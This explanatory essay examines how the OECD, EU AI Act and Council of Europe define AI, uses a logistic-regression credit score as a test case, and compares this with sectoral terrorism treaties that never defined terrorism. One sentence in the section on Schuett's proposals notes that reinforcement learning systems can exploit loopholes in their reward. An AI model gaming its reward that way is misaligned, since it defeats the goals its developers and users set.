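# Regulating AI piecemeal without an agreed definition of AI

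## What would a general definition of AI be for, and why is there none?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things people associate with human intelligence, such as recognising faces, writing text or estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan. *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, by the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (first posted in 2019 and later updated), traces the term to a 1955 text by the computer scientist John McCarthy and colleagues, and finds no generally accepted definition since. One reason is that AI methods overlap with older fields such as statistics and signal processing, as the AI researcher Patrick Glauner notes in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021). Another is that the term's meaning changes over time. McCarthy complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

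Without an agreed definition of AI, lawmakers have still passed rules on police use of face recognition, credit scoring and faked intimate images, often one use at a time. In this piecemeal approach, separate instruments regulate separate parts of a problem, and no overarching treaty generates more of them. The law on terrorism is a precedent. States have never agreed on what terrorism is, but they have concluded 19 treaties on specific acts such as hijacking and hostage-taking. Whether AI law can also manage without a general definition depends first on what a definition is for and how much the existing definitions of AI differ.

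### What a definition does in law

A definition in a statute determines who has duties under it and what a court can enforce. Apart from separate rules for the large models behind chatbots, the EU's 2024 AI Act covers only software that meets its definition of an "AI system". If a company's product meets the definition and serves a purpose that the Act treats as high-risk, the company must keep technical documentation, check its training data and run a quality management system. If the product falls outside the definition, the company has none of these duties, and anyone the product harms must rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection, which apply to any kind of software.

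A general definition is a single definition of a whole subject, such as AI or terrorism, meant for use in many laws. A scope clause states what one particular law or treaty covers. A city that bans its police from using face recognition needs a scope clause but not a general definition of AI.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of European states, opened for signature, separates the definition of AI from the scope of regulation. Article 2 defines an AI system. Article 3 limits the treaty to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, with exemptions for national defence and some other matters. A program that has learned to play chess is an AI system under Article 2, but using it to play chess falls outside the treaty's scope because the game doesn't threaten any of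 those interests.

Nobody has yet produced a fully general definition of AI. The drafters of the convention wrote theirs for that treaty only, and the explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024) says it is "not meant to give universal meaning" to the term. The EU wrote its definition for the AI Act. The closest to a general definition is from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. OECD staff hope that all governments will adopt it, but it is part of a recommendation, which is not binding.

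### Three texts with a common ancestor

The OECD adopted its definition in May 2019, as part of its AI Principles, and revised it in November 2023. The Council of Europe's drafters used the revised version almost word for word. The EU's definition differs from it mainly in the order of the parts.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Council of Europe, Article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
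| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | same | same | same |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
| Operation | can "make" the outputs below | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
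| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | as OECD 2023 | "may influence", otherwise as OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | varying levels | varying levels, in a separate sentence | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | as OECD 2023 |
| Adaptiveness | absent | varying levels, in a separate sentence | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | as OECD 2023 |

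OECD staff have explained each of the 2023 changes. The OECD removed "human-defined" because a system can have objectives that nobody programmed into it. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, for example, learns some of its objectives by imitating human text and others from human feedback. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers text and image generators, although the staff regard content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It replaced "real" with "physical", reasoning that virtual environments are real too.

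The EU definition requires autonomy, while the OECD and Council of Europe definitions mention it only in a closing remark about how systems differ. This difference matters little in practice, because the requirement is easy to meet. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system meets it by producing an output that no human has manually controlled or exactly specified, even if a person typed in all the data.

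The main doubt is about the verb "infers", which all three current texts use but which OECD staff and the Commission explain differently. According to the OECD staff, a system infers how to generate outputs when it passes an input through one or more models and computes a result, as when an image recogniser turns pixels into a label. Read literally, that describes a good deal of ordinary software. The Commission instead ties the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to the building of the system, when developers use AI techniques to derive a way of producing outputs. Those techniques are machine learning, which works from data, and logic- and knowledge-based methods, which work from facts and rules that experts have encoded.

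### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission published its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. They start from recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles. The recital distinguishes AI from simpler traditional software and from systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

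The Commission then describes four groups of systems that it places outside the definition:

- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, such as a model that approximates part of a weather simulation so that it runs faster
- basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database or drawing a sales chart
- classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that a programmer has written down, as in a traditional chess program
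- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

The Commission's first draft of the Act, from 2021, defined AI by a list of techniques that included "statistical approaches", and Glauner pointed out that any program that computes a mean would then count as AI. The guidelines fix this by expressly excluding software that calculates an average from a survey. But one could tell from the list, broad as it was, whether a system counted as AI, whereas the Commission now holds that "no automatic determination" is possible and that each system needs its own assessment.

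Such assessments can reach opposite results. The Commission names "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that make something AI, but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves. It treats early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply rules taken from doctors, as a prominent example of AI. Yet the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a lobbying paper for banks and insurers, puts the "classical expert systems" of health insurers outside the definition, because they apply fixed rules and always give the same result. Recital 12 lends that view some support, and both positions are reasonable readings of the same text.

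### A credit score under the EU definition

In credit scoring, money depends on whether a method counts as AI. Many lenders use logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the current wave of AI. The lender takes facts about past borrowers, along with whether each one defaulted, and fits the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. For a new applicant, the lender multiplies each fact by its weight, adds the results to a constant to get a number z, and turns z into a probability of default with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

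Suppose the fitted rule is z = −2 + 3 × (debt as a share of yearly income) + 0.8 × (missed payments). An applicant who owes half a year's income and has missed one payment gets z = 0.3, which corresponds to a default probability of about 57%. The bank refuses the loan because this is above its cut-off.

The score clearly meets most of the definition in Article 3(1). It runs on a machine, and it is autonomous enough because no human specified its output. It does not adapt after deployment, but under the Act a system "may" adapt, and the Commission confirms that it need not. It has an explicit objective, since the Commission's examples include optimising a cost function or a probability. Its output is a prediction that influences whether someone gets a loan.

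The remaining criterion is inference. The Commission describes supervised learning as learning a mapping from labelled examples and applying it to new cases, and gives the example of fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. A regression fitted to labelled loans matches that description. But paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems used to improve or accelerate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", on the ground that they do not go beyond basic data processing. The Commission suggests that many years of use is one sign of this.

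The finance industry takes paragraph 42 to mean that all regression is excluded from the definition of AI. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, disagrees in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argues that the paragraph excludes regression only when it is used to make another calculation run better, and that regression used to make decisions about people is still included. ICCL adds that under recital 12 a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables any one of "learning, reasoning or modelling", and that the age of a technique should not affect whether it counts as AI.

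ICCL has the better argument about the wording. Finding weights from data is learning in the ordinary technical sense, and the Commission's examples of basic data processing are all systems that do no learning at any stage. The German banks reply that regression is transparent, reproducible and already under financial supervision, so a second set of rules would add cost without much safety. They may well be right, but that is a reason for lawmakers to exempt regression and a weak reason to think the current wording excludes it. The banks also want the test to depend on whether a system is adaptive or hard to trace, but Article 3(1) requires neither.

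Annex III of the Act, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems meant "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2026). If the regression is an AI system, the lender and its supplier face the high-risk rules, which for credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Otherwise, the Act does not apply to it. In that case, a lender could avoid the Act by replacing a neural network with a regression, while making the same kind of decision about the same applicants. Some regulators might welcome that change because a regression is easier to inspect, but encouraging it was not the purpose of the definition.

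In January 2024, a month after the political deal on the Act, finance lobbies warned in the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) that most credit scores rest on traditional statistics such as logistic regression. A year later, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that a dispute between Commission departments over this technique had delayed the guidelines. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Leaseurope, the trade body for leasing companies, claims some credit for moving the Commission towards a narrower reading of the definition. Lawyers wrote in Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) that the exclusion could be "hugely impactful", but warned that authorities and courts might not follow it.

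In April 2026 the German Banking Industry Committee reported "indications" that the EU's AI Office was reconsidering the matter, and said that national supervisors were having difficulty with the interpretation. Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definition of an AI system unchanged, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

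### Should a law define AI at all?

Schuett thinks lawmakers should stop using the term AI to define the scope of their laws. He draws on EU and US law to set out six requirements for legal definitions. A definition must not be over-inclusive, which means covering things the rule was not meant to reach. In the EU, an over-inclusive definition violates proportionality, the principle that the Union may do no more than its objectives need. Nor must it be under-inclusive, because a law that misses things it was meant to reach fails to achieve its purpose. It must also be precise and understandable, because people have to know what the law asks of them. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law breaches due process if people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Schuett adds, as good practice, that a definition should be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort, and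 flexible, so that it still works as technology changes.

Schuett then tests a range of definitions from computer science, legal scholarship and policy, including the OECD's of 2019 and the EU's draft of 2021. They are over-inclusive because they cover game-playing programs that need no regulation. They are also under-inclusive. For example, a definition that requires a system to achieve its goals excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians, even though regulators should worry about such a car. And they are imprecise, since definitions based on "intelligence" or "goals" replace one vague word with another. Schuett finds it debatable whether the definitions are understandable or practicable, and concludes that they clearly meet only the requirement of flexibility.

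Those verdicts concern older texts and need some adjusting. The pass on flexibility looks generous now that the OECD has had to revise its wording after four years. The breadth of the current EU definition does little harm, because the Act imposes duties only on certain uses. The European Commission expects that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under it. Schuett similarly called the definition in the 2021 draft an "empty shell", because two annexes set the real scope, one listing techniques and the other listing high-risk uses. But the final Act kept the list of uses and dropped the list of techniques. The definition itself now has to settle which techniques count as AI, and the quarrel over regression shows that its wording affects the Act's scope.

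Schuett would have lawmakers name the source of the risk instead of AI. The source can be a technical approach (how developers made the system), an application (what people use it for) or a capability (what it can do). Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, is a technical approach with known hazards, such as systems that exploit loopholes in the reward. Face recognition is an application. The ability to make decisions without a human is a capability, and EU data protection law already uses it as a criterion.

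These categories do better than "AI", but by Schuett's own scoring none meets all six requirements. Each is precise, understandable and practicable. Only applications avoid over-inclusiveness, and all three are under-inclusive, because risk seldom comes from one factor alone. He proposes combining them, for example in a rule for police face recognition systems that rely on supervised learning. This makes the rule more exact but also easier to escape, because each added condition excludes some systems. A police force could avoid it by buying a system trained on unlabelled images. For credit scoring, it would be simplest to name only the application. A law on "automated assessment of creditworthiness" would cover both the regression and the neural network. Glauner, who mostly opposes AI-specific regulation, similarly concludes that bans should name the use without mentioning AI, because someone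 may later achieve the same thing by other means.

The approach works less well when a system has no particular application. Schuett concedes this for a future AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, and would focus on capabilities instead. Some later laws use the amount of computation that went into training a model.

The opposing view is that law needs the definition first. OECD staff write that governments that want to regulate AI "need a definition to act as a foundation", and that if they all choose the same one, their rules can work together across borders. The Council of Europe's drafters gave a similar reason for borrowing the OECD text. Some legal scholars have called for a single legal definition of AI, while others think it unworkable. Another argument for a definition is that statutes are full of vague terms and courts cope with them. Schuett answers that some terms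 are vaguer than others and that "AI" is among the vaguest. He adds that leaving judges to decide what counts as AI only changes who has to make the decision. He allows that lawyers from common law countries, who are used to definitions that courts develop case by case, may mind this less than he does.

The OECD's argument holds for any law that uses the term AI to set its scope, as the AI Act does, but it does not show that a law on credit scoring or face recognition has to use the term. Sharing a definition across borders helps, but less than the matching texts suggest. A supplier can ask the same questions everywhere, but the answers may differ, because the Council of Europe lets each party specify the definition further in its own law without narrowing it, and the Commission's guidelines bind neither courts nor national supervisors.

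## How did states write treaties against terrorism without defining it?

Most treaties against terrorism do not mention terrorism, just as a law on credit scoring does not have to mention AI. Their drafters named an act, such as hijacking, and set out what states must do about anyone suspected of it. A treaty that covers one kind of act without defining terrorism as a whole is called a sectoral convention. States have been writing these since the 1960s. They have also tried several times to agree on a general definition, and the attempts of the 1930s and 1970s show why that was much harder.

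### Two attempts at a definition

In 1934 a Macedonian separatist assassinated King Alexander of Yugoslavia and the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, in France. Italian courts refused to extradite the fugitives, citing the political offence exception, the traditional right to refuse extradition for political crimes. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, spent the next three years drafting a treaty to avert a conflict over the affair, as the legal scholar Ben Saul recounts in *Defining Terrorism in International Law* (2021).

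The League of Nations' *Convention for the Prevention and Punishment of Terrorism* (1937) defined acts of terrorism as criminal acts against a state that are "intended or calculated to create a state of terror" among particular people, a group or the public. The definition is circular, and some critics at the time thought it open to abuse. States had to outlaw a list of acts, including killing a head of state and destroying another state's public property, but only where the act also met this definition, so a court could not apply the treaty without deciding whether an act was terrorism.

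The treaty never entered into force, and it would probably not have changed the outcome of the case that prompted it. Article 8 left extradition subject to any limits in the requested country's law or practice, including the political offence exception. Article 10 required a country to prosecute a foreigner it did not extradite, but only if it had refused extradition for "a reason not connected with the offence itself". A refusal because the crime was political is connected with the offence, so the suspect could still go free. Saul explains that many governments wanted to keep this discretion because authoritarian rule was spreading and they did not want to weaken political asylum.

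The next major attempt came after Palestinian militants attacked the Munich Olympics in September 1972, in which eleven Israelis died. Kurt Waldheim, the UN Secretary-General, asked the General Assembly to discuss measures against terrorism, and the United States proposed a treaty. The American draft covered anyone who unlawfully killed, seriously injured or kidnapped another person, if the act had an international element and the attacker meant to harm a state's interests or extract concessions from a state or an international organisation. It exempted acts by or against a state's soldiers during military hostilities.

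Arab and African states and China saw the draft as an attempt to criminalise national liberation movements. Stuart Casey-Maslen (2024), in *Defining Terrorism in International Law*, points out that the draft's exemption would have protected guerrillas who attacked soldiers in an armed conflict. It would not have helped movements that were too loosely organised, or fighting on too small a scale, for the law to recognise an armed conflict. Governments also disagreed about violence by states. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of countries outside the Cold War blocs, wanted international law to condemn Israel for occupying Palestine and South Africa for apartheid. Socialist states accused the Western powers of imperialist violence.

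On 18 December 1972, the UN General Assembly adopted a compromise, *Measures to prevent international terrorism which endangers or takes innocent human lives*, by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions, according to a United Nations voting table. Its full title also includes a study of the causes of terrorism, which "lie in misery, frustration, grievance and despair". The American ambassador, George Bush, blamed the weak text on Arab pressure on African states and on wider discontent with the West, according to a summary in the US State Department's *The Olympic Attack and the Anti-Terrorism Initiatives, September−December 1972*. A new committee of 35 states then debated until 1979 without agreeing on a definition, causes or measures.

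Narinder Singh (2017), in *The United Nations' Efforts at Combatting International Terrorism*, quotes the chairman of the Assembly's legal committee, who reported early on that every member was ready in principle to condemn terrorism, but that doing so seemed impossible without identifying it more precisely. Saul regards the obstacle as political, since a treaty can define anything its parties agree on. Clearer drafting could not have settled whether a bomb planted against a colonial government was terrorism.

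### Listing acts instead

Casey-Maslen describes the sectoral conventions as a way to bypass this divide. That fits the treaties that the General Assembly adopted from 1973 onwards, but the method is older. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, had already sponsored treaties on crimes aboard aircraft in response to a practical emergency. The Commonwealth's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, a legal commentary from the early 1980s, counts 67 hijackings between 1930 and 1967, then 35 in 1968 and 87 in 1969. ICAO's members asked for a study in September 1968, and a conference at The Hague adopted a treaty in December 1970. By the time of the commentary, 100 states had joined.

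States could agree so quickly because hijacking endangered all of them, whatever they thought of a hijacker's cause. JTA's *Tekoah Passage of Resolution on Terrorism Cripples UN* reported that even the 1972 resolution invited governments to ratify the existing treaties. A year later, while the new committee was failing to define terrorism, the General Assembly adopted a convention on attacks against diplomats and political leaders.

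The United Nations' *International legal instruments* lists 19 instruments, dating from 1963 to 2014. Seven of them are protocols or amendments that extend or update older treaties. The other twelve are separate conventions:

| Year | Convention | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Tokyo, offences on board aircraft | acts that endanger safety in flight |
| 1970 | Hague, seizure of aircraft | hijacking |
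| 1971 | Montreal, safety of civil aviation | violence on board that endangers a flight; planting explosives on aircraft |
| 1973 | Internationally protected persons | killing, kidnapping or attacking diplomats and leaders abroad |
| 1979 | Hostage-taking | holding a person to force someone else's hand |
| 1980 | Nuclear material | theft, unlawful possession and threats of use |
| 1988 | Rome, maritime navigation | seizing ships; violence that endangers them |
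| 1991 | Plastic explosives | making or moving explosives without a detectable marker |
| 1997 | Terrorist bombings | explosive and other lethal devices in public places |
| 1999 | Financing of terrorism | providing or collecting money for attacks |
| 2005 | Nuclear terrorism | possessing or using radioactive material in order to do harm |
| 2010 | Beijing, civil aviation | using an airliner as a weapon; cyberattacks on air navigation |

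Saul finds references to terrorism in only three of the treaties (1997, 1999 and 2005). One could add the hostage-taking convention, whose preamble calls the crime a "manifestation" of international terrorism. The word has little legal effect even where it appears. Under the bombings convention, a prosecutor must show that someone intentionally planted or set off a device in a place such as a station or a government building, and meant to kill, injure seriously or cause extensive destruction. A teaching module from UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, notes that the treaty mentions acts meant to "provoke a state of terror". But states must also punish bombings without that aim. In the talks on nuclear terrorism, governments argued for four years about how to define terrorism and then left the definition out.

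These offences would be far too broad as definitions of terrorism. The hostage-taking convention applies to a gang that kidnaps a banker for ransom, and the hijacking convention applies to someone who seizes a plane to escape a dictatorship. The breadth does little harm, because governments want to punish kidnappers and hijackers anyway. The drafters also don't have to decide which of these people are terrorists.

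States still disagreed about how the treaties should apply to liberation movements. When the General Assembly adopted the 1973 convention, it stated in an attached resolution that the treaty could not prejudice the right of peoples to fight colonialism, foreign occupation and apartheid. Burundi declared on joining that it would not apply the convention to members of liberation movements it recognised, and Italy answered that Burundi's accession was invalid until it withdrew the declaration. Pakistan made a similar declaration when it joined the bombings convention, and many states objected. The hostage-taking convention instead excludes certain wartime cases, including some in wars of self-determination, and leaves them to the law of armed conflict, provided that law already obliges states to prosecute the hostage-taker or hand him over. These disputes were about exceptions for particular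 people and did not change the listed acts.

### A hijacker in a third country

The Hague Convention of 1970 shows how such a treaty works. The Irish Department of Foreign Affairs printed its fourteen short articles in *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* (1976). Suppose a citizen of Arland boards a domestic flight in Belmark, on a plane registered there. He belongs to a movement that wants independence for part of Arland and is angry that Belmark sells weapons to Arland's government. After take-off, he shows the pilot a grenade and orders her to fly to Corvia, where he surrenders on the runway and asks for asylum. Belmark calls him a terrorist, but many Corvians consider him a freedom fighter. All three countries have joined the convention.

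The convention applies because the plane landed outside the country where it is registered, even though the flight was meant to be domestic.

**The offence.** Article 1 makes it an offence for a person on board an aircraft in flight to unlawfully seize or control it by force, threats or other intimidation. Attempting to do so is also an offence, as is helping the hijacker while on board. A plane is in flight from when its outside doors close after boarding until someone opens one to let passengers off. The man with the grenade meets every condition. The word "unlawfully" protects people with a legal justification, such as police officers who retake the plane. The convention does not specify whose law decides what is justified, but according to the Commonwealth's commentary, an act justified under the law of the country of registration would certainly not be an offence.

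A hijacker's motive is irrelevant under the convention, even if it is political. The commentary contrasts this with the older law of piracy, which covers only acts committed for "private ends". On a common reading, that phrase would exclude a hijacker with political aims.

**The duty to criminalise.** Article 2 of the convention obliges each party to make hijacking punishable by "severe penalties" under its own law, so a country without a suitable law must pass one. Britain's Hijacking Act 1971, for example, covers hijackers of any nationality on aircraft registered anywhere. Because every party must outlaw the same act, these laws also help meet the dual criminality rule, under which a state extradites only for conduct that is a crime in both countries.

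**Jurisdiction.** Article 4 specifies which countries must give themselves the legal power to try the hijacker. Belmark must do so because the plane is registered there, and Corvia because the plane landed there with him still on board. If an airline had leased the plane without a crew, the country where that airline has its main place of business would also have to do so. Article 4 does not require this of Arland, his own country, but the convention lets Arland use any jurisdiction it has under its own law.

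The rule for the landing country was new and controversial. Suppose the crew had overpowered the man over the open sea and then landed in Corvia. The crime would have ended before the plane reached Corvian airspace and might have involved no Corvians, but Corvia would still need the power to try him. If he then escaped to a fourth country that had joined the convention, that country would also need the power to try him, unless it extradited him to one of the others.

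**Custody.** Article 6 requires Corvia to detain the man, or otherwise make sure he stays, once it is satisfied that the circumstances warrant this. Corvia must start a preliminary enquiry immediately, help him contact a representative of Arland, and notify Arland and Belmark. After the enquiry, it must report its findings to both states and indicate whether it intends to try him. Article 9 requires it to help the passengers and crew continue their journey and to return the plane.

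**Extradite or prosecute.** Belmark now asks Corvia to extradite the hijacker. Article 8 removes several technical reasons Corvia could give for refusing. If the two states already have an extradition treaty, it automatically covers hijacking. If they have none and Corvian law requires one, Corvia may treat the convention itself as the legal basis. For extradition purposes, the crime counts as having taken place in Belmark's territory, even if most of it happened elsewhere.

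But Corvia does not have to extradite him. The conference accepted neither mandatory extradition, which Eastern bloc delegates wanted, nor an American proposal to give priority to requests from the country of registration. Corvia's other legal conditions for extradition still apply, so its courts may refuse because they consider the crime political. If they do, Article 7 obliges Corvia, "without exception whatsoever", to submit the case to its own authorities for the purpose of prosecution. Lawyers call this duty "extradite or prosecute".

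The duty does not guarantee a trial, because Corvia's prosecutors keep their usual discretion and may drop the case if the evidence is too weak. But they must decide as they would for any ordinary serious crime, so sympathy for the man's cause is not a proper reason to let him go. The Commonwealth's commentary predicted from this wording that states would probably prosecute in "the vast majority of cases".

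Corvia can carry out all these duties without deciding whether the man is a terrorist. It has to establish that the doors were closed, that he took control by a threat, that the plane landed with him aboard, and that he is still in the country. Corvian ministers can keep calling him a freedom fighter while they comply. The extradition hearing comes closest to raising the question, because a court may have to decide whether the crime was political. If it refuses extradition on that ground, the Hague Convention requires Corvia to send the case to its own prosecutors, whereas under the 1937 convention the refusal could have ended the matter.

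Later drafters copied this duty. Article 7 of the 1971 Montreal Convention (Refworld, *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts Against the Safety of Civil Aviation*) has almost the same wording. According to Singh, every sectoral convention up to 1991 contains the duty except the Tokyo Convention, which leaves the definition of crimes to national law, and the plastic explosives convention, which mainly regulates how states make and store the explosives.

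### Removing the political offence exception

The political offence exception protected fugitive rebels and dissidents from extradition, and governments began narrowing it long before the League's treaty. From 1856, Belgium allowed extradition for assassinating a head of state or government even if the motive was political, and other Western countries followed. In the 1890s, states tried to exclude anarchist violence as well, arguing that anarchists were enemies of every political system. They could not agree to go much further, because nationalist and separatist violence often had foreign sympathisers.

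The Hague Convention does not address the exception. The Commonwealth's commentary acknowledges that this looks like a serious weakness, since many hijackers had political motives and states had often used the exception to protect them. But it argues that the omission allowed for wide membership. Few governments would have joined a treaty that forced them to hand over people they regarded as political refugees, but they could accept a duty to prosecute them instead. This is a reasonable defence of a treaty written in 1970, although the treaty leaves the trial to the country most likely to sympathise with the accused.

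In 1994, after the Cold War had ended, the General Assembly declared that criminal acts meant to provoke terror for political purposes are unjustifiable, whatever the reasons given. The declaration created no crime, but it showed that fewer governments were willing to defend the exception for such acts. Singh names three later conventions that barred the exception, on bombings (1997), financing (1999) and nuclear terrorism (2005).

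Article 14 of the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999) states that none of the treaty's offences counts as political for the purposes of extradition or legal assistance, so a state may not refuse a request on that ground alone. Article 15 keeps part of the old protection by letting a state refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request is a pretext for punishing someone for race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinion. Courts therefore examine the requesting government's motives rather than whether the crime was political. Even without such grounds, a state need not extradite, because Article 10 lets it submit the case to its own prosecutors instead.

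Suppose, in the invented case, that a sympathiser in Corvia knew the plan and paid for the grenade. If Corvia and Belmark have both joined the financing convention, the change means Corvia cannot refuse to extradite the sympathiser merely because the crime was political. Oddly, Corvia can still refuse to extradite the hijacker for that reason under the original text of the Hague Convention.

### A list and a general clause

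According to a treaty document of the US Congress, the financing convention began with an initiative led by France in the G8, a group of large economies. The usual method did not suit financing. Hijacking a plane is recognisably a crime whatever the hijacker wants, but sending money is criminal only because of what the money is for. The drafters therefore had to specify which uses of money counted, and they did so in two ways.

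Under Article 2(1), a person commits an offence by unlawfully and wilfully providing or collecting funds, intending or knowing that someone will use them to carry out either of the following:

- **(a)** an act that is an offence under one of nine earlier treaties, which an annex lists
- **(b)** any other act meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian, or anyone else who is not actively fighting in an armed conflict, if the nature or context of the act shows that its purpose is to intimidate a population, or to force a government or international organisation to do something or refrain from it

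Paragraph (a) uses the method of the sectoral conventions. Someone who pays for a hijacker's grenade commits the offence because the Hague Convention is in the annex, and a court need not consider whether the hijacker wanted to frighten anyone. Paragraph (b) applies to killings that none of the listed treaties covers. A donor who buys rifles for a group that plans to shoot shoppers until the government releases prisoners is guilty, because the shootings are meant to compel a government. Paying a hired killer to murder a relative for an inheritance is not an offence under (b), because that murder has no such purpose. Paying for an ambush of soldiers in battle is not an offence under (b) either, because the soldiers are taking an active part in the fighting. Under either paragraph, the attack need not happen, because Article 2(3) does not require proof that anyone used the money.

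The list can also be changed. A state that has not joined one of the nine treaties may declare that, for its own purposes, the treaty is not in the annex, and many states have done so. The parties can add a new treaty if it is open to all states, is in force and has been joined by at least 22 of the convention's parties. An addition passes unless a third of the parties object within 180 days, but it binds only those that ratify it. This procedure lets the parties extend paragraph (a) to future crimes without renegotiating paragraph (b).

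Saul calls paragraph (b) the closest that any of these treaties comes to a general definition of terrorism, though only for the limited purpose of criminalising financing. Casey-Maslen thinks states could conceivably adopt it as a general definition, and cites the lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who finds it "certainly the clearest". Di Filippo criticises it as the lowest common denominator. The paragraph sets the scope of one treaty and does not use the word terrorism.

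Governments nevertheless treated Article 2(1)(b) as a definition of terrorism. It is the one part of Article 2 that describes attacks by their purpose instead of referring to a list, and states resumed their old argument about armed resistance over it. Egypt declared that it does not consider armed resistance to foreign occupation to be terrorism within the meaning of that paragraph. Jordan made a similar declaration, and Syria entered a reservation to the same effect. Many other states objected to these statements.

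States still joined the convention, which had 190 parties by June 2025, more than any other sectoral treaty on terrorism, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Prosecution of Terrorism as a War Crime* (2025). States have still not agreed on the Draft Comprehensive Convention, the general UN treaty that India proposed in 1996, although it uses almost the same test of intimidating a population or compelling a government.

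## What did the terrorism treaties achieve, and what did they miss?

Almost every state has joined the main sectoral conventions. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) includes four of the five conventions that the General Assembly adopted, all except the one on nuclear terrorism. Among the aviation treaties, ICAO's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, a register for the Montreal Convention, lists 190 parties, and its register for the Hague Convention lists 187. The figure for the nuclear material convention comes from the UN Secretary-General's report *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* (2025).

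| Convention | Parties |
|---|---|
| Financing of terrorism (1999) | 191 |
| Montreal, safety of civil aviation (1971) | 190 |
| Hague, seizure of aircraft (1970) | 187 |
| Internationally protected persons (1973) | 180 |
| Hostage-taking (1979) | 176 |
| Terrorist bombings (1997) | 170 |
| Nuclear material (1980) | 165 (May 2025) |

The UN has 193 members, and its convention against torture has 176 parties, exactly as many as the one on hostage-taking.

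These totals somewhat overstate the agreement, because states can join with reservations. Venezuela joined the Montreal Convention but reserved the right to consider "clearly political motives" when refusing to extradite or prosecute, unless the attackers had extorted money or injured someone. Britain and Italy replied in 1985 that this reservation was invalid because it limited the duty to prosecute. The United Arab Emirates declared that joining did not oblige it to apply the treaty to Israel.

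Countries with very different legal systems now define hijacking and hostage-taking in closely matching ways, as the conventions require. According to Saul, most states had no crime of terrorism between the 1960s and the 1990s. They used ordinary and national security offences, and added the treaty offences for cases that crossed borders.

American prosecutors relied on two such offences against Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese man who led the hijacking of a Jordanian airliner at Beirut in June 1985. The hijacking's only connection with the United States was a few American passengers. Lebanon had joined the Hague Convention, but it was in a civil war and did not try him. In 1987, FBI agents lured him onto a yacht in international waters and arrested him. A court in Washington convicted him of hostage-taking and air piracy under laws that Congress had passed to carry out the two conventions. An appeals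 court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Yunis* (1991). The treaties gave the United States a crime to charge and jurisdiction over a foreigner's acts abroad, but the FBI still had to trick him to get him into court.

### The Lockerbie dispute

On 21 December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Three years later, Scottish and American prosecutors charged two Libyans, and the British and American governments demanded that Libya surrender them.

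Libya defended itself by citing the Montreal Convention, which requires states to extradite suspects or prosecute them. Libyan law did not allow the extradition of citizens, so Libya opened its own investigation and argued that the convention required nothing more. In March 1992, it sued Britain and the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. Article 14(1) of the convention allows this if the states cannot settle a dispute by negotiation or agree on how to arbitrate it. According to ICAO, about two dozen countries have opted out of that paragraph, including China, France and Russia, but Libya, Britain and the United States had not.

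Britain and the United States suspected the Libyan state of involvement in the bombing, so they did not trust a Libyan trial. They turned to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions on Libya at the end of March, while the ICJ was still considering Libya's request for temporary protection. Two weeks later, the ICJ refused the request because duties under the UN Charter override those under other treaties. In 1998 it decided it could hear the case, but it never ruled on whether Libya had complied with the convention. Libya handed over the two men in 1999 for trial by Scottish judges in the Netherlands. The judges convicted one, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi, in 2001 and acquitted the other. The governments dropped the ICJ case in 2003.

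The convention gave both sides an agreed description of the crime and a court in which to argue. But letting a state choose between extraditing and prosecuting a suspect works only if other countries trust its prosecutors. They are unlikely to do so when the state is itself under suspicion, and in this case it took years of sanctions and bargaining to get a trial.

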